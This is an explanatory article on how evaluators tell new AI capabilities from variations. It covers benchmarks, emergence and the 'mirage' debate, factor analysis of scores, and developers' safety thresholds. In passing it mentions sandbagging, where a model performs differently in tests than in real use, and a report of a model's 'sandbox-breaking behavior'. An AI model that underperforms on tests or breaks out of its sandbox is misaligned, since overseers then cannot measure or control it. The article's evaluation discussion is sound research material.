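# How to tell new AI capabilities from variations on existing ones

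## What makes an AI capability new?

An AI capability is something that an AI system can reliably do over a class of tasks under stated conditions, such as adding whole numbers of up to ten digits without a calculator or translating business letters from English into French. Developers announce new capabilities with almost every release, and evaluators (academic researchers, government institutes, and the developers' own safety staff) then have to work out what has changed. The system may have an ability that no earlier system had, perform an existing task more reliably, or combine two existing abilities. These cases can look alike because in each one the system gives a right answer where its predecessor gave a wrong one.

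Most of the systems in question are large language models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes these as deep neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers call this first stage pretraining and its product the base model. They then train the base model further, with examples of instructions and good replies or with rewards for right answers, and place the result in a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

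A model that can add and translate is given a sum in French: *combien font vingt-sept plus trente-cinq ?* It correctly answers *soixante-deux*, sixty-two. The previous model got this wrong. Does the newer one have a new capability?

### Capability, score and elicitation

One right answer is a score from a single occasion, and the model might fail if twenty-seven were changed to twenty-eight. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that developers use to compare models, does not by itself show whether the underlying capability is stable or carries over to other tasks. The paper also says that a wrong answer to a reasoning problem may come from the reasoning, from memory or attention, or from poor coordination among them. Likewise, the older model may have failed the French sum because of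 the addition, the French number words, or the step from one to the other.

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo follows psychology in treating abilities as latent variables, which can't be observed directly, and tests as instruments for measuring them. He argues for looking past single tasks by pointing to board games. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but took about twenty more years to match people at Go, using a completely different approach, so people could infer little about Go from the success at chess. He and a co-author count two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. By this criterion, adding and French are clearly separate. Awkwardly, adding *in* French might also count as a separate ability, since one can imagine a model that is perfect at both arithmetic and French but can't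 combine them.

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, sampling or light training that evaluators use to bring out what the model can already do. Suppose the older model had replied "62" in digits and the marking scheme accepted only words. One more line in the prompt would have raised its score from zero to full marks, with no change in the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, commits it to measuring the full extent of what its models can do. Its remedy for sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use, is elicitation that overcomes the problem or, failing that, a cautious upper bound on the model's true level.

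To show that a capability is new, evaluators need to test both the older model and the newer one, with equal effort to elicit the capability from each. If they spend a month on the newer model and an afternoon on the older one, they may conclude that a capability is new when the older model already had it.

### New compared with what?

A capability is new only relative to a reference set, which is whatever it is being compared with. Four reference sets are in common use, and whether the French sum counts as new depends on which one is used.

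Release announcements mostly compare a model with the previous one. By that standard the French sum is new, but so are many results that look like better reliability on closer inspection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from a test in which models look for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that had already been published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and the earlier Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, so both models could already do the task. The article also includes stronger evidence of a new capability. According to an unnamed security firm, every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Even so, a model that missed a bug in one search may still be able to find it.

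The base model is a stricter comparison. If it sometimes produces *soixante-deux* when given a few worked examples in its prompt and a hundred tries, then the later training made a rare success common rather than creating the ability from nothing.

One way to judge whether a capability is new is to compare it with the model's training data. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem written in French. French school exercises are common on the web, and if the training data included this exact problem, the model may be reciting the answer. If the data included many French arithmetic problems but not this one, the model has applied a familiar pattern to different numbers. If the data included arithmetic and French but never arithmetic in French, the model has combined two things it learned separately, which is more interesting. Outsiders can rarely search the training data to find out which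 case applies.

The most demanding way to judge whether an AI's output is new is to compare it with everything humans already know. A correct answer to 27 + 35 would not qualify, but Anthropic claims that a result from Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, does. Help Net Security reports that a 1983 result showed that black holes form abruptly as certain large theoretical universes heat up, and that physicists began the calculation for very small ones in 2003 but gave it up as too laborious. Anthropic says that Fable completed it, largely on its own, and found that the change is abrupt there too. If that holds up, the result is new to everyone, although people already knew they wanted to do the calculation. To find out whether the ability was also new, somebody would have to give the same calculation to the previous model.

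### Variation, recombination and new method

Novelty depends on how far a capability is from existing ones, as well as on the choice of reference set. The smallest difference is variation, which applies the same ability to changed particulars like other numbers, names or formats, such as *quarante et un plus trente* in place of the first sum. The next is recombination, which joins existing skills or methods in a way not seen before. For example, a model that has never encountered arithmetic in French reads the number words, adds them, and translates the total back into French.

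The highest level of novelty is a new method. For example, a model that could only recall sums it had seen might work out carrying for itself, adding column by column and taking the extra ten to the next column. Previously it could not add two forty-digit numbers however often it tried, but now it can work out any sum, in any language whose number words it can handle.

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, drew the best-known distinctions of this kind long before language models, to describe human creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), she defines a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative (H-creative) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl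 who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the same comparison first, but that doesn't make the girl less imaginative.

Boden thinks P-creativity, the ability to produce ideas that are new to the person who has them, is the kind to study if you want to know what a mind can do. Much the same is true for evaluators, since a model that rediscovers a theorem without having met it shows as much ability as one that proves it first. But Boden's example, a girl who comes up with an idea from *Macbeth*, depends on her not having read the play. A schoolteacher could reasonably assume this about a pupil, but an evaluator has to check whether a model has seen the idea before, and *Macbeth* is almost certainly in the training text of any large language model. Boden adds that one might withhold the credit if an adult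 had slipped the key ideas into a conversation with the girl. Evaluators have the same worry about a prompt that contains half the answer.

Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how new ideas come about. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, and finds possibilities that the rules already allowed. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. In *Creativity*, Boden (1994) gives the example of the nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that molecules like benzene were open strings of atoms. Kekulé proposed that benzene was a closed ring, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

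Boden's three kinds of creativity match the ladder only loosely. Combination corresponds to recombination, and carrying in addition looks like a transformation. But exploration covers everything from doing another sum with different numbers to composing most of Mozart's music, since Boden sees Mozart as a great explorer of musical spaces rather than a great transformer of them.

On Boden's account, a change of rule is deeper the more other decisions depend on it. Her 1994 lecture illustrates this with a set of rules that two researchers wrote to generate houses in the style of Frank Lloyd Wright. Decisions about balconies come late in the procedure and don't affect the overall design. The fireplace comes early and other decisions depend on it, so adding one changes the structure of the whole building. Depth is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to judge whether a change counts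 as exploring or transforming. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, concedes that there is no clear line between the two, since even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before.

### Is all invention recombination?

There is a serious argument that no capability reaches the highest level of novelty. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth in which every new idea is a reconfiguration of old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. His example, retold in the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, is Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, which involved trying thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus.

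W. Brian Arthur, who studies the history of technology, argues that new technologies always come from existing ones and that "there are no exceptions" (quoted in Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study [STIAS], 2019). In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, he breaks satellite navigation down into satellites, atomic clocks, computing chips, radio receivers and transmitters. Radar exploited a new phenomenon, the reflection of radio waves by metal objects, but engineers could use it only because they already had transmitters and receivers.

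If Arthur is right, "it only recombines" is a poor reason to dismiss an AI system, because the same is true of the jet engine. But producing a new combination is not much of an achievement in itself. Boden remarked in 2009 that a computer can produce novel combinations endlessly, and that it is hard to get ones worth having. Weitzman likewise argues that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to process an abundance of potential ideas into usable form. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) argues that in research, chaining several well-known facts into a correct new one isn't terribly difficult, but finding an important one is.

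Boden replies that combination theories can explain improbable ideas but not ideas that the old rules made impossible. For example, rearranging open strings of atoms never yields a ring. A combination theorist could reply that Kekulé combined two already familiar things, rings and molecules. Both descriptions fit the case, which suggests that listing a thing's ingredients won't settle how new it is.

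Arthur (2009) argues in *Does Technology Evolve?* that variation improves a technology only once it exists, and that no number of small changes turns a piston engine into a jet. He also says that part of a technology's value comes from the further technologies it leads to, and observes that only a few technologies become building blocks for others.

He and a colleague, Wolfgang Polak, tested this on a computer. They started with a simple logic circuit, the NAND gate, and had a program wire copies together at random. They also gave the program a list of useful functions, and any circuit that performed one of them became a building block for further combinations. Most combinations did nothing useful. Some elementary circuits appeared after a few hundred steps, and after about a quarter of a million the program had built an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When the experimenters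 removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits never appeared. The adder is made entirely of NAND gates, but the intermediate circuits let the program make larger advances in a single step.

A capability can combine existing ones and still be new to some degree, depending on what the combination makes possible. Answering sums in French allows little beyond arithmetic in French, whereas carrying digits allows addition of numbers of any size and provides a basis for multiplication. But it can take years to learn what a combination makes possible, which is too long for a company deciding whether to release a model next month. Chemists, for example, spent many years exploring what Kekulé's ring structure for benzene allowed.

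### Why safety thresholds turn on novelty

That decision now depends partly on whether a capability is judged to be new, because developers set their safety thresholds by capability. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability most closely only if, among other conditions, the risk is "net new", meaning that the same harm would not be possible at that scale, for that kind of actor or at that cost with existing tools. The suggested baseline for existing tools is 2021. This adds a fifth reference set, the tools people had before these models. Under it, an outcome that specialists could already achieve counts as new once beginners can achieve it.

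OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical capability creates a qualitatively new threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

The line between a new capability and a variation on an old one is not always clear. In cybersecurity, a model can count as Critical by devising novel attack strategies, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The second might be an old skill at enormous scale. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra, and in September it classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. The label alone does not show which of the two criteria a model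 met.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological risks distinguish known weapons from novel ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, says it has CB-1 capabilities, which relate to non-novel weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. The card for Mythos 5.1 explains CB-2 as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons, and Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of this. The test is therefore indirect, since evaluators assess whether the model can stand in for a scarce expert and infer from that whether it could help with something new. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold.

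The November evaluation of Mythos 5.2 suggests that a model can greatly speed up research without adding much novelty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams worked through research scenarios with the model's help. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic decided not to trigger CB-2. The blogger agrees, but he wants to know what higher number would have triggered it, and he is not convinced that this method will catch a step change in advance.

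## Does a sudden jump in a score show a new capability?

Evaluators often look for sudden jumps in capability by giving the same test to a series of models of increasing size and plotting the scores. If the small models score almost nothing and a bigger one does well, the line turns sharply upward, and evaluators may conclude that the bigger model has gained a capability the others lack.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave such abilities their usual name, "emergent", in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On their graphs, scores stay close to those from random guessing until the models reach some critical size, then rise well above that level. The best-known example is adding three-digit numbers. Krakauer and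 colleagues quote scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion.

Another of their examples, Word in Context, shows how badly extrapolation can fail. It measures whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the significant architectural changes they had suggested.

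The critical size for an ability can change, though. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it, and this has clearly happened in some cases. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step) and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

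| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. The effect is larger for longer answers, and with thirty tokens the same improvement in accuracy per token raises the score from about 0.1% to 74%.

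The addition scores also look less dramatic when converted to per-digit accuracy. If each answer has three digits and errors are again independent, exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the individual digits right. The last step is still large, but it spans a thirteenfold increase in model size, and the two smaller models were already beating the roughly 10% expected from blind guessing. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer's team found this kind of pattern when they changed the measure, with models getting more of the digits right as they grew.

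Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They warned that exact matching could make a build-up of small gains look like emergence. They also checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, by measuring the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. On that measure, even the small models were improving while their official scores stayed near chance.

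*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains the limits of the mirage argument. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that if an ability is called emergent because it is unpredictable, a continuous measure can remove that reason. They don't object to exact matching itself. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on one measure and gradual on another.

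Reliability is a better sign of a new capability than a sudden jump in score. A model that gets only 43% of the digits right isn't useful for accounting. The largest model can do most three-digit sums and the 13-billion-parameter model can't, even if scores improve smoothly between them. The mirage argument shows that people could have predicted the capability, but it doesn't show that smaller models already had it.

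### Thresholds that remain under smoother measures

Compounding errors can't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick one option, not get a chain of tokens right. But each answer is still scored as either right or wrong, so checking these jumps fairly requires a measure that can change by small amounts.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran that test. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores against pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text) instead of model size.

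On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On MMLU, which offers four options per question, the models scored about 25% until the loss reached that threshold.

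The researchers then replaced accuracy on the two exam sets with the probability the model gave to the right option. If a model were slowly learning the answers, this probability would rise slowly, even before the right option became its first choice. But the probability curves had the same threshold as the accuracy curves.

They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. The score fell before the threshold, but it can fall without the model learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, whereas a model that gives 25% to each option scores 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Exact matching can hide real progress, but switching to a continuous measure can make a model seem to progress when it hasn't.

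This is good evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain everything, but it has limits. Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually, not suddenly, once they had left the level of chance. The evidence that the curve bends at that point also comes mainly from the three long training runs, because the 28 smaller models, which trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on those four test sets.

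The experiment also undermines the idea that emergence depends on model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so a smaller model with more training could match a larger one with less. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't. Comparing models by loss is more sensible than comparing them by size, but it only works cleanly when they share the same training text and the same way of splitting it into tokens, which successive commercial models rarely do.

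### What changes inside the network

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Besides the work of Du's team, it cites studies from 2025 and 2026 that found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples, or in internal representations.

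Looking at single examples can reveal changes that an average hides. If a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly, but at different times, its overall loss can still fall smoothly. A 2026 method called POLCA sorts training examples into groups whose losses change together. Some of these groups correspond to a concept that the model learned abruptly, even though the overall loss curve shows no sudden change.

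The best-studied internal change is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens feed into the next prediction, and an induction head continues repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, it finds what followed the first A B and predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which these heads formed within a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models also became much better at using long contexts in that window. The measure was the difference between the loss on the 500th token of a text and the loss on the 50th, which involves no pass mark.

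The experimenters also changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, because two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other. With this change, one-layer models learned to use context in this way, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it earlier. These results are much stronger evidence of a causal link than a bend in a curve.

A score can also jump suddenly when the change inside the model is gradual. A small network learning clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial, quickly memorises the sums in its training set but fails on others for a long time. Then its score on unseen sums rises sharply, a phenomenon called grokking. Researchers who analysed the finished network found a circuit that added using trigonometric identities. In earlier saved copies, the same circuit had grown gradually while the test score was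 flat. The score jumped once the circuit was complete and the network had dropped its memorised answers.

Grokking is one of the clearest known cases of a new capability. The network went from recalling sums to working them out, much like a model that learns to carry digits. But the score jumped late and gave a misleading picture of how the ability developed.

Some other reports of transitions are weaker evidence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a sudden shift in the vocabulary of a 3.6-million-parameter model during training on Shakespeare, with no sign of it in the loss curve. The result may be real, but we can infer little from it about models thousands of times larger. Also, anyone who tries enough statistics will find one that changes sharply at some point.

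### A stricter test

Krakauer and colleagues think most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it allows a new and shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure are enough to predict the flow of water in a pipe, without the position of every molecule. The change that makes the shorter description possible does not have to be abrupt.

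Under Krakauer and colleagues' definition, a jump in a language model's score is not enough to show emergence. Researchers would have to find a new, more compact representation inside the network and show that it explains the performance, so that they could predict the model's behaviour without tracking individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last control loop is in place. Adding the loop makes the program's performance jump, but nothing has emerged in their sense.

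They list several kinds of evidence and expect at least some of them in a real case. The network might reorganise as it grows, or pass quickly from one phase to another. It might use compressed representations, build a new internal "alphabet" for the regularities in its data, or apply what it learned on one task to different ones.

Few cases come close to showing a new capability. One candidate is the grammatical ability of a model whose loss dropped sharply as an internal structure for syntax appeared, which also seemed to allow a simpler description. Barez and colleagues report a similar result, in which suppressing the syntactic structure delayed the grammatical ability that normally followed it. Another candidate is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. A later study claimed that this was a large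 "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the representation drives the model's predictions.

Their most confident example comes from a type of image-processing network, not a language model. In unpublished work, the network's performance improved as the statistical structure of its weights changed, and they accept this as an emergent capability. The clock-arithmetic network also looks like a strong case, since a short piece of trigonometry explains how it gets its answers. For large language models, they judge the evidence incomplete in every case. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes of mechanism.

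The test may be too strict for some purposes. A large model could add numbers using thousands of overlapping shortcuts, with no compact representation, and still be right every time. It would fail the test but still have the capability. Similarly, a model that can break into a well-defended computer system is a risk even if its mechanism is untidy. A compact mechanism does, however, give a better reason to expect the ability to extend to untested cases.

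### How predictable are the jumps?

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. Researchers also cannot yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help.

One such method uses the fact that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers measure how far the point of emergence shifts with the amount of extra training, then estimate where it would lie with none. Barez and colleagues report that this worked for models with up to four times the training compute of those used to make the forecast. This is useful, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year,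 so the forecasts cover less than a year of growth.

### Checks that a jump should survive

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out several checks to make before accepting that an ability has emerged. The easiest is to replace exact matching with a continuous measure, such as the share of correct digits or the probability of the right answer. If the jump becomes a gradual rise, the larger model may still have a new capability, but the jump is no longer evidence of a sudden change in how the model works.

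Evaluators should also vary the prompt. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, performance at adding large numbers jumped when researchers changed the prompt to tell models to work step by step, rather than improving gradually with size. Model size still mattered, because Wei and colleagues found that prompting for intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more. Zhao recommends comparing results with worked examples in the prompt, with instructions alone, and with neither. If a jump in addition scores disappears when the examples are removed, the larger model may have become better at learning from examples rather than at adding.

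A test score may also combine questions on which scores change differently from model to model. Suppose half the questions are hard, and five successive models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% on them. The other half are easy but contain a trap that catches the middle models, so the scores there are 60, 50, 40, 50 and 60%. The overall scores are then 35, 35, 35, 45 and 55%. It looks as though a new capability appeared at the fourth model, but plotting the two halves separately shows that scores on the hard questions rose by the same amount at every step.

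Repeating the training run with a different random starting point shows whether a jump comes from the method or from chance. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs, although a few runs differed substantially. This check is practical for small models but nearly impossible for the largest ones because of the cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a single frontier training run costs about $500 million. Developers therefore usually train each of these models only once, and a jump between two releases may reflect changes in data, training methods and harness as well as size.

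The most informative check is to look inside the network for a mechanism that explains the jump. Zhao wants researchers to test the mechanism by intervening on it. Disabling it should remove the ability, and putting it back should restore the ability. Finding the mechanism before the score jumps would be even better, because it would give a warning. But in nearly all of this work so far, researchers have started with a finished model, identified the circuit behind an ability they already knew about, and then traced that circuit back through copies of the model saved during training.

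## Does a new benchmark measure a new ability?

Outsiders can rarely inspect the network of a commercial model, so most claims about new capabilities rest on test scores. A high score on a new benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained the ability in the benchmark's title, because the benchmark may measure much the same thing as older ones. For example, a test of arithmetic in French adds little if you can work out each model's score from its scores in arithmetic and in French.

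Researchers check for this overlap by comparing the scores of many models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 1 means that scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rank order on 17 benchmarks and also found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, so the subject of a test seems to matter less than one would expect.

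### From correlations to a number of abilities

Factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human test scores, tries to explain correlations like these by a few unobserved abilities, called factors. In the simplest version, a model's score on test *j* has two parts:

score on test *j* = λⱼ × *g* + a part specific to test *j*

Here *g* is the model's general ability and λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on it. If the scores are standardised, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the observed correlation is much higher, the two tests share something besides *g*, and the researcher may add a second factor.

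The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. Ilić and Gignac found an average loading of 0.81, and their general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. A single factor didn't fit the data well enough, so they added a weaker one that only some of the tests shared. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a version of this design, the bifactor model, in which each benchmark has its own factor besides the general one. The bifactor model shows directly how much a benchmark adds beyond the general factor, but only on the assumption that the general and specific factors are uncorrelated.

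Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to the scores of 96 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one effort setting) on twelve benchmarks. Each standardised benchmark contributes one unit of variance, and the first component captured 9.53 of the twelve units, or 79%.

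To decide how many components were real, Zhu compared them with components from random data of the same shape. The second component measured 0.91 units, below the threshold of 1.57, so only the first passed this test.

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed results from 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu cites a 2026 study that found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a more lenient rule for keeping factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in 156 models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three passed the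 comparison with random data.

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI.

A more basic problem is that factor analysis counts only the ways in which models differ on the chosen tests, so it can miss new capabilities. If all 96 configurations can spell, there will be no spelling factor. If only one of them has learned to do something remarkable, that ability will probably add too little to the total variance to produce a factor either. Finding one factor therefore doesn't mean that models have only one ability.

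The smaller components can also have mundane explanations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half the variance and the second is of borderline significance. The second gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest. The component probably reflects what Anthropic, Claude's developer, chose to work on.

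### When two tests of a benchmark disagree

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks that take many steps with tools, measure anything that academic ones don't. Four of his twelve benchmarks were economic. For the structural test, he removed the effect of release date and checked whether these four formed a factor of their own. They didn't, since his rule again kept a single factor.

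He also hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, first using a plain average and then using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared in three of the four hidden benchmarks individually.

The structural test found no separate factor, even though one number wasn't enough in the predictive test. This is partly because a second factor has to be large to stand out from random data when there are only 96 configurations, whereas even a small one can improve predictions. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic scores. That suggests the scores as a whole have more than one dimension, but it isn't evidence of a special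 economic ability. The result also depends on the method, because the advantage of using three factors reversed when Zhu replaced the linear models with decision trees, which fitted the economic scores less well.

Zhu recommends that the makers of a new benchmark run both tests on it. A benchmark that passes both measures something distinct, while one that fails both measures the general trend of progress again. This is a sensible minimum, but a benchmark for an ability that no existing benchmark covers also needs outside evidence, such as performance in real work.

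### Single scales of capability

If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, it can serve as a ruler. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one that can compare models that never took the same tests. They assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65.

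The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with a scale that is easier to read. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and values are meaningful only in comparison with one another. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with 173.4, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 169.8.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, has a scale with more meaningful units. It estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert and fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model takes. By May 2026, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion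 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Ho and colleagues' capability estimates largely agree with METR's time horizons, explaining 85% of the variance in the logarithm of those horizons.

### Why a fast rise is not evidence of a new ability

Epoch AI finds that the top score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It also finds that since the first of these models came out in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

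The index can't show that reasoning at length is a new ability, though it may well be one. The formula gives each model a single number, so every improvement appears as a rise in *C*, whatever its cause. Two models with the same score could each gain ten points, one by becoming slightly better at everything and the other by learning to do something new that helps a great deal on a few benchmarks and not at all on the rest.

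How fast progress looks also depends on how the scale was built. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its trend became steeper even though the models were the same. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

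A model can also gain a new ability without moving much on the scale if few benchmarks test it. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their field.

### The residual test

Evaluators can better look for a new ability in the scores they can't predict from the common scale. They can use the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted scores, as a test.

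They start with earlier models that have taken both the old benchmarks and the new one, and fit a formula that predicts the new score from the old scores. Then they find out how good the formula is by leaving out one model at a time, refitting, and predicting the score of the missing model. The typical size of the misses is the prediction error. Finally they predict the score of the latest model and calculate

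(actual score − predicted score) / prediction error

Suppose a model's scores on old benchmarks predict that it will score 40% on the new one, with a usual error of 6 points. If the model scores 42%, the gap is a third of the usual error, and the benchmark has shown nothing new. If it scores 75%, the gap is almost six times the usual error and needs an explanation.

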